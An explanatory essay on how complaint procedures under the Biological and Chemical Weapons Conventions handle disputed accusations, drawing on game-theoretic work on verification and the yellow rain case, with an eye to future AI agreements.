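# Disputed accusations under weapons treaties and their lessons for AI agreements

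## How a treaty complaint works

Arms control treaties usually include a complaint procedure for a member that believes another has broken the treaty. The member can put questions to the other state, call a meeting and, under some treaties, request inspectors. Most of the experience with such procedures comes from two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that members comply. States that agreed to limit what they do with artificial intelligence would also need a complaint procedure and would run into many of the same difficulties.

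Complaints under the two weapons treaties often end with both sides claiming to have won. In September 2022, delegates from 89 BWC members spent five days in Geneva discussing Russia's charge that the United States was doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Afterwards, US State Department spokesperson Price (2022) declared the claims "strongly refuted" in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*. Russia and seven other states concluded in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022) that the questions "still remain unresolved". The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) recorded only that members had reached no consensus on the outcome. Nobody at the meeting had the authority to rule on who was right. Following the steps a state would take to pursue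 a complaint helps explain why.

### The routes under the BWC

A state that suspects a breach normally begins by sending the other government a diplomatic note with its questions. The other government chooses which facts to give in reply, and the asking state alone judges whether the answer is adequate. In the Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), members promised each other a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach, but they set no deadline and did not define "specific".

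The asking state has a little information to start with. Every year by 15 April, members are supposed to exchange declarations on their research laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. Nobody audits these declarations. Members conceded in the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) that not all of them took part, and that some declarations were late or incomplete.

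Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) obliges members to consult each other about any problem in applying the treaty. Since 1991, any member has been able to demand a formal consultative meeting open to all members. The member does not need to win a vote or try bilateral talks first. The demand goes to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, which keep its official papers. They must tell all members at once, hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements, and convene the formal meeting within 60 days. According to UN Library Geneva, only Cuba, in 1997, and Russia, in 2022, have used the procedure, once each.

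Getting a meeting is therefore easy, but establishing the facts there is hard. Delegates see what the accuser and the accused choose to present. They may call on technical experts or ask for help through the United Nations, but the treaty gives them no staff to investigate on site.

The delegates then decide under rule 28, the voting rule of the treaty's five-yearly review conferences, which the 1991 procedure borrows. The BWC Review Conference's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, in its 1996 wording, requires a simple majority on matters of procedure. On matters of substance, delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president postpones the vote for 48 hours and tries again for consensus. After that, a decision can pass with two thirds of those voting, provided that they are also a majority of all the states taking part. Abstainers do not count as voting,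 but because of the second condition, a conclusion in a meeting of 89 states would need at least 45 votes in favour however many delegations abstained.

So a vote is legally possible, but in practice BWC members work by consensus, which means that a body adopts a conclusion only if no member objects. This works well for negotiating new commitments, since no state ends up bound by something it refused. It works much less well for judging a complaint, because any definite conclusion will go against either the accuser or the accused, and both are members who can block it. A meeting to judge a complaint will therefore most likely end without a conclusion, whatever the evidence.

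Under Article VI of the BWC, a member that "finds" another in breach may lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council and should attach all possible evidence that the complaint is valid. A state that merely has a problem to raise can seek consultation under Article V, but Article VI is for a state that has already concluded that another member is in breach, and no neutral body examines the matter first. The Council then decides whether to order an investigation and who carries it out. All BWC members have undertaken to cooperate with any investigation it orders. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Russia lodged the first such complaint in October 2022, 47 years after the treaty took effect.

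A substantive decision in the Security Council takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can therefore block an investigation of itself or an ally. The BWC's drafters foresaw this problem, but a proposal that the five give up the veto for such investigations failed. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter offers a partial remedy by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council deals with that dispute by peaceful means. Council members have mostly ignored this duty since about 1960, and even if a party did abstain, an ally could still cast a veto.

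The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism avoids both the consensus rule and the veto. Any UN member can report a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can send investigators on his own authority. The Security Council encouraged him to do so in resolution 620 of 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed technical guidelines for the work in 1990. He draws on a list of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The investigators report their findings, and nobody votes on whether they are correct.

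The UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism is probably the best fact-finding instrument available for biological weapons, but it has two large limits. First, investigators need the permission of the state whose territory they want to enter. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have promised to "cooperate fully", which is weaker than an obligation to admit investigators to a particular site. Second, the mechanism covers only alleged use, so it can't investigate a charge that a laboratory is secretly developing a weapon. In 1991 Chile, Panama, Peru and Venezuela proposed that any BWC member should be able to ask the Secretary-General for an inquiry into any compliance concern, but the Third BWC Review Conference confined its text on his investigations to use and the threat of use.

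### Why the BWC has no inspectorate

The negotiators of 1972 included no provision for inspection in the treaty, partly because making a vaccine takes largely the same equipment and organisms as making a weapon, and a dangerous quantity can be grown quickly from very little. In 1991, members set up a group of experts to study verification and asked it to judge each possible measure by several criteria. Two of these are still hard to satisfy: whether the measure could distinguish prohibited activities from permitted ones, and how far it would expose companies' trade secrets.

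The experts' work led to negotiations on a protocol with compulsory declarations, site visits and an independent body to investigate complaints. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. Less than two hours before that winter's review conference was due to close, the US delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, the Acronym Institute reported. The 91 states present adjourned for a year to avoid outright failure.

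Since 2007, the BWC has had a small support unit in Geneva that services meetings but has no power to inspect. Members have at least returned to the subject of verification. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among seven topics a working group was still negotiating in August 2025.

### The routes under the CWC

A complaint about chemical weapons starts from a much better position because the CWC already has inspectors on staff. They are part of the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that Article VIII sets up alongside a Conference of all members and an Executive Council of 41 of them. No single state has a veto in the Conference or the Council. On matters of substance, the Conference tries for consensus but can decide by two thirds of those voting after a delay of 24 hours. The Council decides such matters by two thirds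 of all its members.

Article VIII also provides for technical assistance, the mildest of the routes. A member can ask the Technical Secretariat to evaluate a chemical, for example after a poisoning on its own soil, without accusing anyone. The Secretariat's experts collect and analyse samples and report to the state that asked. No political body has to approve the result, and the experts do not rule on whether another member has broken the treaty.

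Under Article IX, a state with doubts about another member can question it directly, and that member must answer within ten days. The state can also send its question through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the member then has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can demand more information. It can also have the OPCW's Director-General assemble experts to examine the available information and tell the Council whether it supports the concern, which no BWC body has the staff to do.

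The strongest tool in Article IX is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site, declared or undeclared, on another member's territory. The request goes to the Director-General, whose inspectors gather the facts, and the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council votes within hours to stop it. The inspection therefore proceeds if the Council cannot agree, whereas an investigation under Article VI of the BWC needs a positive vote in the Security Council. After the inspectors report, the Executive Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right.

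Routine inspections do not make challenge inspections redundant. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, Tucker reviewed the treaty's first decade and found that routine inspections covered much less than the treaty bans. The ban applies to any toxic chemical intended for hostile purposes, while routine inspections centre on three lists of known agents and ingredients. At industrial plants, inspectors generally ran their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which reports only listed chemicals and hides the rest to protect trade secrets. A government planning to cheat would have good reason to choose an unlisted agent. Challenge inspections are supposed to close that gap, but Tucker counted them among the measures that members had so far failed to use effectively.

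The investigation of alleged use comes last. A member can request one under Article IX, or under Article X if it believes it has come under chemical attack. A team from the Technical Secretariat interviews witnesses, takes samples and sends a factual report to the Executive Council. The report must include any laboratory finding, such as an impurity, that might identify where the chemical came from. The original rules do not tell the team to name a culprit. If the alleged attack involves a state outside the treaty, the OPCW works with the UN Secretary-General.

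### Four questions in every dispute

People argue about whether an accusation "was proved" as if that were one question. There are four, and each calls for different evidence.

A treaty complaint raises the question of whether an alleged event, such as a gas cloud, an outbreak or a shipment, took place. Witnesses, samples and medical records can help answer it, and inspectors who arrive quickly can do a great deal to establish what happened.

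Whether an activity is prohibited under the BWC or the CWC depends on its purpose, so states can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether there was a breach. The BWC bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes, and the CWC uses a similar test. Under the BWC, a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The dispute at the 2022 meeting was about the purpose of the work at the Ukrainian laboratories, and swabs and air samples are poor evidence of purpose. Nobody needed to prove that the laboratories existed or that the United States had supported them.

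Attribution is a finding about who carried out an act, as distinct from a finding that the act happened. A laboratory may identify a nerve agent beyond serious doubt and still be unable to tell who released it. Attribution tends to rest on other evidence, such as flight records, intercepted conversations, or knowledge of who possessed the agent, and much of this comes from intelligence services that will not reveal their sources.

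Even after a breach is proven, the response is a political decision. The BWC prescribes no penalty. In 1991 Nigeria complained that this weakened the treaty and proposed classing breaches as minor or major, with sanctions for each, but the final declaration did not take up the idea. Under the CWC, the Conference can recommend collective measures and refer the most serious cases to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

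Both sides can benefit from confusing the question of whether an attack took place with the question of who carried it out. An accuser can present a positive laboratory result as if it showed who was responsible, while the accused state can use a real weakness in the attribution to suggest that no attack took place.

The first three questions also need a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a body states a finding. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. International investigators often use "reasonable grounds to believe", which is a lower standard than the criminal one. Neither the BWC nor the CWC sets a standard. A state that complains under Article VI of the BWC should submit "all possible evidence", but the article does not specify how much is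 enough. A body might be practically certain that someone used a chemical weapon but have only reasonable grounds to believe that a particular army did it. It should then state the two findings separately, each with its own standard.

### Four situations that look alike

From a distance, all disputed complaints look the same: one government accuses and another denies. At least four different things may be going on.

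The accuser may have made an honest error, believing the charge on evidence that later turned out to have an innocent explanation. It helps to give independent scientists early access to the raw material and to give governments a way to withdraw a charge without humiliation.

A complaint may also rest on an unproven suspicion, where the known facts fit lawful activity about as well as they fit a breach. Such a suspicion may well be correct, and it calls for more fact-finding. A procedure that treats it as slander will discourage states from raising concerns early, when answers are easiest to get.

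A charge is unsupported if the accuser has offered nothing that makes the charge more likely to be true. It may be a bad-faith accusation, made by a state that does not believe it or does not care whether it is true, but governments can also sincerely believe a charge without good grounds. Outsiders can usually judge the evidence better than the motive. Whatever the motive, the accused state deserves a body that can close the case and give its reasons.

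Finally, the accused state may deny a well-supported charge. Its best course is then often to manufacture doubt, which means trying to make a sound finding look unsettled. More talks will not solve this problem and may even make it worse. The remedy is a finding the accused state cannot block.

These remedies conflict. Patience is right when a suspicion is unproven, but it helps a government that is guilty. Quick dismissal protects the victim of an invented charge, but it would also throw out a true charge whose proof was slow to arrive. A complaint procedure therefore can't do much good until someone establishes which situation applies, and that takes people who gather facts and a body able to state what the facts show. A BWC meeting that works by consensus is assured of neither, and in all four situations it can end with a report that records no consensus.

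## Why an unprovable accusation can still pay

A government that takes a complaint to a body that works by consensus can expect no ruling. Some governments file complaints anyway, and guilty governments still bother to deny them. Both choices make sense if these governments care how other states react. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised the issue in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

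### What follows detection

In 1961, negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests under a future test ban. Iklé thought they were neglecting half the problem, because a government tempted to cheat considers both whether others would catch it and what they would do next. If it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even very good inspections will not deter it. A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) had identified four possible reactions: world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have held without the treaty, and measures that go beyond restoration.

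Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. Threatening only to restore the military balance is also a weak deterrent, since a cheat gains if it escapes notice and, if caught, ends up roughly where it would have been with no treaty. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence therefore requires punishment, but to punish a cheat the injured states must spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

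Roberts (2001) returned to the problem forty years later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. He counted nine changes in circumstances, including over thirty arms control measures that the United States had joined and a range of new treaty bodies and sanctions. But he judged that the problem had "changed hardly at all", and found few cases where anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Treaties with many members had added a difficulty, because a breach often threatens only the violator's neighbours. For example, Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

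States that want to avoid the burden of punishing a violator have a motive to judge the evidence inadequate. Roberts reported that many US allies thought American evidence of violations was chronically unreliable, and added that they must also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. A government can sincerely doubt the evidence and also find that doubt convenient, so its doubts are a poor guide to how good the evidence is.

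### How far evidence moves an audience

Some of the disagreement needs no bad faith at all. The game theorist Barry O'Neill explained why in a paper on treaty verification. As O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, set it out, a reasonable observer combines two things: how likely a violation seemed before the evidence came in, and the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The calculation is simplest in odds:

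odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In an example with invented numbers, the accuser's friends think a charge is 90% likely to be true (odds of 9 to 1), while the friends of the accused think it is 10% likely (1 to 9). Investigators then report a finding that is three times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. The first group moves to 27 to 1 (about 96%) and the second to 3 to 9 (25%). Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about whether the charge is probably true.

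| Likelihood ratio of the finding | Audience that began at 90% | Audience that began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 25% |
| 9 | 99% | 50% |
| 81 | 99.9% | 90% |

Bringing the sceptics to 90%, where the believers started, takes a ratio of 81. Four findings with a ratio of three each would be enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, but only if the findings do not share a source of error. If they do, the extra findings add little, just as four witnesses who all heard the same rumour are worth little more than one. Sophisticated equipment does not guarantee a high ratio either, because a laboratory test prone to false positives would often give a positive result even if the accusation were false.

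O'Neill stresses that the starting belief may rest on long experience of the other government's aims rather than on prejudice. He illustrates the resulting disagreement with two American documents from 1987. The Reagan administration published a list of twelve Soviet violations or "likely" violations, and the Arms Control Association, a group that favoured such treaties, answered it point by point. By O'Neill's count, six of the disputes were mainly about the facts and two were partly about them.

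The arithmetic so far assumes that both audiences accept the same ratio. But a sceptic may believe that the investigators work for the accuser and would have reported the same thing regardless. For that sceptic the ratio is one, and further reports from the same investigators will change nothing. This is why attacking the investigators is an effective way for a guilty state to create doubt. It doesn't need a better account of the event if it can persuade people that the finding would have been the same whatever had happened.

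### Accusations and results that move nobody

An accusation is itself evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the accuser rarely makes false charges. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government would accuse its rival 95% of the time when the charge was true and 90% of the time when it was false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so an audience that thought the charge 10% likely should raise its estimate to about 10.5%. If a government would instead accuse in 60% of true cases and only 2% of false ones, the ratio is 30, and the same audience should raise its estimate to 77% before anyone has seen a sample.

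O'Neill found the same flaw in how US intelligence agencies rated their ability to monitor treaties. In 1979 they reserved "high confidence" for systems with at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. A system can score perfectly on that scale by reporting a violation every time, whether or not one occurred. Its reports carry no information unless it also has a low rate of false alarms.

A denial should usually do little to change anyone's mind, because innocent governments deny accusations and so do nearly all guilty ones. But an accused state may also hand over records that would be hard to fake, and these deserve weight because a guilty state would struggle to produce them.

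If a meeting would fail to reach agreement both when the charge is true and when it is false, an inconclusive result has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change anyone's belief about the charge. A BWC meeting under the consensus rule is close to this position. Each side can correctly say afterwards that the outcome fits its own account, because it fits both accounts equally well.

An inconclusive report from investigators with real access can be stronger evidence. Suppose they would report no finding in 30% of cases if the state were guilty and in 60% if it were innocent, clearing it in the other 40%. An inconclusive report is then half as likely if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. It should lower the believers' estimate of guilt from 90% to about 82%, and the sceptics' from 10% to about 5%. Anyone interpreting an inconclusive result therefore needs to know how likely the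 investigators were to find a breach if there was one.

### When filing and denying pay

If an accusation may persuade nobody, why make it? Suppose a state gains attention worth *g* as soon as it files. If some body later finds the charge baseless, which happens with probability *q*, the state loses *p*, in reputation or through a formal penalty. It does better to file whenever

*g* > *q* × *p*

If an accuser gains 1 from a baseless charge and loses 10 if exposed, the charge benefits it only when the chance of exposure is below 10%. The consensus rule pushes that chance towards zero, because the accuser can block a finding that the charge was baseless, so almost any gain is enough to make the charge worthwhile. Harsher penalties for abusive complaints will not help by themselves, since the expected loss is still zero if the chance of exposure is zero.

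An accusation can benefit the accuser even if it persuades no sceptics. It makes the accused state spend time answering and gives the accuser's friends something to repeat. It can also damage the treaty, which some accusers may want. O'Neill observed that opponents of arms control had sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening agreements.

The condition also explains why accusations lose their value as evidence. When states risk almost nothing by filing, they file both sound and baseless charges, and outsiders learn very little from a filing. Suppose a competent body would reject a baseless charge half the time and a sound one 5% of the time. If a state loses 10 when its charge is rejected, its expected loss is 5 for a baseless charge and 0.5 for a sound one. A state that stands to gain 1 will file only if its charge is sound, and outsiders can reasonably take its complaint seriously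 from the start. If the body rejected sound charges as often as baseless ones, the same penalty would deter both, so the body has to be accurate before penalties are made severe.

A guilty state faces a similar choice about denial. Denying the breach gains it time and gives its friends a reason to keep protecting it, but it risks an additional loss if a body establishes both the breach and the lie. Denial is in the state's interest when the gain exceeds the probability of such a finding multiplied by that loss. The consensus rule keeps that probability close to zero too.

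A body with the power to rule on accusations would make exposure more likely, but Iklé's problem would remain. If other states won't react, exposure adds little to the guilty state's losses, so denial is still worthwhile even when exposure is nearly certain. Denial takes little effort, and it is most useful when third countries want an excuse to stay out of the quarrel, because it lets them truthfully say that the facts are disputed.

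### What inspection games establish

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. Modellers assume that any violation is strategic and look for an inspection scheme that makes compliance the other party's best choice.

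The early work on inspections came out of test-ban negotiations in the early 1960s, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Mathematicians asked how an inspector should use a fixed quota when each visit to a suspicious site leaves fewer to deter later violations. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the research that followed, including the finding that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it. O'Neill doubted that governments could do this, because a government bound to a fixed rule would sometimes have to accuse a state it believed innocent and lose a treaty it wanted to keep.

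In O'Neill's own model, one state decides whether to cheat, and another sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to accuse it. The observer's preferred outcome is no cheating and no accusation, so it should accuse only when guilt is likely enough to justify the risk of accusing an innocent state. If a wrong accusation would hurt the observer three times as much as a correct one would help it, it should wait until guilt is at least 75% likely.

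Results about honest inspectors do not apply to a bad-faith accuser, which has different preferences. When *g* is greater than *q* × *p*, it does better by accusing an innocent state than by staying silent. If it also gains by accusing a guilty one, it will accuse whatever the evidence, so better evidence will not change its behaviour.

Even between honest parties, better verification can leave an observer less certain that a guilty signal means a violation. In one of O'Neill's numerical examples, a poor test signals "guilty" in 30% of cases where there is a violation and 20% where there is none. For a better test, the figures are 76% and 10%, which raises the likelihood ratio of a guilty signal from 1.5 to 7.6. Because the other side knows the test has improved, its probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. The observer should therefore be 63% sure of a violation when the poor test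 signals guilt, but only 50% sure when the better test does, because cheating has become so much less likely. The better test is still well worth having, since it prevents most of the cheating.

So an accused state can legitimately argue that it would have been foolish to cheat under such close watch, but the argument has limits. In 1979 a US satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that was consistent with a nuclear explosion. Some people objected that the sea there was too rough for a sensible test site, but O'Neill pointed out that an implausible site might also make a state hiding a test more confident of escaping blame. In his model, the greater the disadvantages of cheating, the lower the initial belief that the state cheated, but strong enough evidence can still overcome that belief.

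### Transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why even a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspections. Inspectors who come to check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. In the paper's model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. An agreement can hold only if monitoring reveals enough to make secret arming not worthwhile, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces.

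If states can watch each other well enough with satellites or spies, they can agree to limit weapons without inspections. If they need inspections, they can still agree as long as these reveal few other secrets. If inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too many other secrets, there will be no agreement, although both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited large warships that spies could see under construction, and in the failure to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections.

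Coe and Vaynman's most useful example of a disputed accusation is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by then and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the obstruction concerned his palaces and the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded him. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

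US intelligence analysts overrated Iraq's refusal to open its palaces to inspectors as evidence of guilt. If a guilty Iraq would have blocked access 95% of the time, and an innocent one, afraid of a coup, 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a refusal proves less when an innocent state has more to fear from inspectors. The analysts also discounted the lack of direct evidence of weapons programmes because Iraq was known to be good at concealment. They had grounds for this, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. But if analysts expect to find nothing when a state is guilty, their conclusion rests almost entirely on what they already believed.

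Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that there would have been no war without the conflict between transparency and security. That is harder to accept because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the US government. Roberts reported that US leaders had hinted they would keep sanctions until Saddam was gone, even if inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons. An accused state has little reason to admit inspectors if being cleared will not end the pressure.

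The conflict is sometimes less severe. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections and proposed a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report a breach and keep everything else secret, and the Iraq inspections show how they can lose that trust.

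Their model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never falsely signals one. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway. Because it leaves out false alarms, the model explains why states refuse inspections better than how they quarrel over a false charge.

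### What the models leave out

Both the payoff condition and the inspection games treat a government as a single rational actor. Real governments also speak to voters, legislators and rival officials. Roberts described an American debate in which one camp regarded arms control as a dangerous delusion and expected dictatorships to cheat, while another assumed that accusers were acting in bad faith to bring the treaties down. In such a debate, a complaint can bring political rewards at home even if no foreign government believes it, and withdrawing it can be politically damaging even after the officials who made it have begun to doubt it.

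The payoff condition is a poor guide to accusations made in sincere error. A government that believes a false charge will see almost no chance of a finding against it, so a penalty will not deter it from filing. The same penalty may deter a more careful government that has a sound suspicion but knows its evidence is thin.

States also deal with each other repeatedly. O'Neill's model covers a single decision to accuse. Coe and Vaynman's model covers many periods, but both states know each other's payoffs from the start, so neither can gain or lose a reputation for honesty. In practice, a state that makes a bad accusation may suffer for it years later, even if no institution rules against it. Roberts thought this had happened to the United States. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan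 and Southeast Asia. In Roberts's view, after the administration failed to win support for the charge, many friendly governments concluded that they could not trust Washington to get its evidence right.

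## Witnesses and laboratory tests in the yellow rain case

The yellow rain affair began when refugees from Laos said that aircraft had sprayed a sticky yellow substance on their villages. Most were Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces during the Vietnam War. The Carter administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. This would have broken both the BWC and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war. In March 1982 the U.S. government's *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* presented conclusions "fully shared by all relevant agencies", and Haig's successor, Shultz (1982), issued an update under the same title in November.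 The Soviet Union denied the charge. Two decades later the United States had still not retracted it for Southeast Asia, according to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001).

No Western observer saw any of the alleged attacks in Southeast Asia, and Laos and Vietnam kept investigators out. The public case therefore depended on refugees' accounts, doctors' observations and laboratory tests of samples that refugees and soldiers had brought across the border.

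### Interviews with refugees

In June 1979 two US officials interviewed 22 Hmong refugees in Thailand, 19 of whom described a yellow agent. An Army medical team did 38 more interviews that October. Meselson and Robinson (2008) heavily criticize the team's methods in *The Yellow Rain Affair*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, had led the scientific opposition to the charge since 1983, so they are parties to the dispute, but they quote the government's own telegrams and testimony at length. The Army team's interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed an attack, which left out anyone who might have disagreed. The questionnaire opened by asking about the refugee's health "prior to this incident", so the team had assumed an incident before hearing any answers. Tucker adds that former officers of the Hmong army ran the camps where nearly all the accounts from Laos originated.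 Refugees who hoped for asylum in the West also had a reason to tell American officials what the officials seemed to want to hear.

The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin later examined the records of 217 interviews. US officials had described a typical pattern of injury, but she found that only five people described the full pattern. Bloody vomiting appeared in 8% of the accounts, bloody diarrhoea in 10%, and rashes or blisters in 21%.

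Interviewing improved in November 1983, when a joint team from the State and Defense Departments began three years of work in Thailand. The team re-interviewed earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same place at the same time. One Hmong man had said he saw attacks on a village and witnessed six deaths. When the team asked how he could have seen them while he was fighting in the distant jungle, he said that other people had told him about them. Another man described gas attacks in front of a group but denied them when interviewed alone. A resistance leader who had lived since 1975 on Phu Bia, the mountain where US reports placed most of the attacks in Laos, said he had never seen any evidence of one. Three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months, although the interviewers of 1979 had often recorded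 an exact day.

The team thought the refugees were unreliable witnesses whose stories needed corroboration, but it did not accuse them of lying. In November 1985 it told Washington that the information on Laos was still too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never announced this, and Meselson and his colleagues learned of it from telegrams they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

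The Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center (AFMIC), which managed the blood and tissue testing, replied that the attacks had largely stopped by 1983 and that the earlier reports were still sound. This reply doesn't explain why witnesses changed their accounts of those earlier attacks, or why the leader from Phu Bia had seen nothing in the years when the attacks were supposedly at their worst.

Katz and Singer give a stronger defence of the early testimony in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), for which they worked through 8,529 pages of declassified documents. Katz was also a consultant to the State Department. They trust the accounts from before 1983 more than the later ones, because by 1983 refugees had learned that being a victim brought benefits. They also found that more than 60% of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with other intelligence, such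 as known battles and flight paths. This agreement is good evidence that the refugees came under attack but weak evidence that the attackers used chemicals, because a refugee who had survived an ordinary air raid and blamed poison for a later illness would also name a place and time when aircraft were overhead.

People who doubt that the Hmong were poisoned can easily come to doubt that they suffered. *Ignorance as Bias*, a commentary in the *Hmong Studies Journal*, says the American radio programme *Radiolab* did this when it dismissed Hmong testimony as hearsay. *Radiolab*'s presenters later acknowledged that they had neglected the fact that many Hmong had died.

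### Medical signs

In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested that the refugees' symptoms matched poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds that grow on grain. Trichothecenes can cause vomiting, blistering and internal bleeding. Haig's report compared the symptoms with those of trichothecenes and six known chemical weapons, but not with the effects of ordinary disease, smoke or explosions. Vomiting, diarrhoea and breathing trouble are common among people fleeing a war, so they were weak evidence of poisoning.

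When doctors examined patients near the fighting, they usually found another cause. The joint team investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found no medical confirmation of any of them. It attributed the symptoms of five men in a Bangkok hospital to battle fatigue, smoke, heat stress or a combination of these. Blast injuries were enough to explain why one soldier had vomited blood.

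Schiefer, a veterinary pathologist who investigated for the Canadian government in February 1982, took the other side in *The Possible Use of Chemical Warfare Agents in Southeast Asia* (1983). He argued that no disease known in the region could strike people, animals and plants at the same time. This is a good argument if the reports of dead livestock and withered crops were accurate, but those reports came from the same refugees, and Schiefer noticed many inconsistencies, even between statements by a single witness. He also conceded that immediate deaths did not fit T-2, the trichothecene at the centre of the case, unless the attackers had added something to make the body absorb it faster.

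The lack of medical proof is not strong evidence that nothing happened in Laos. Refugees needed about two weeks to walk to Thailand, so the most severely injured would have died on the way or never set out, and the survivors' injuries had time to heal.

### What the laboratories found

When Haig spoke in 1981, his physical evidence was a single sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that a Thai army officer gave it to an American embassy official after Khmer Rouge soldiers fell ill in the area it reportedly came from. The soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying and no chemical shells, and an American doctor who examined patients in the area suspected malaria, other natural disease or battle fatigue. The Army noted mould on the plant. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported trichothecenes in the sample.

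Watson and her colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish before another test had confirmed the result, but they were told that the news would come out anyway. In a memorandum, Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to keep it from the press for a few days to secure "the maximum impact". The memorandum is evidence that officials were in a hurry and wanted publicity, but it does not show that anyone involved believed the charge to be false.

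Other laboratories then developed their own tests. The counts below come from Meselson and Robinson, Robinson and colleagues, and Tucker. "Environmental" samples include leaves, powders and soil.

| Laboratory | What it tested | Trichothecenes reported |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples in a 1983 paper; environmental samples | Nearly 40% of the blood and urine samples; five environmental samples |
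| Rutgers University | One powder obtained by ABC News; tissue from one autopsy | Both |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental and 20 blood, urine or tissue samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |
| French defence laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks (no count given) | None |
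| Canadian defence scientists | Blood from 270 Thais who had reported no attack | Five people |

Schiefer also reported that laboratories in several countries found small amounts of these toxins in samples from Thai villages, where an aircraft had reportedly sprayed a yellow substance in February 1982.

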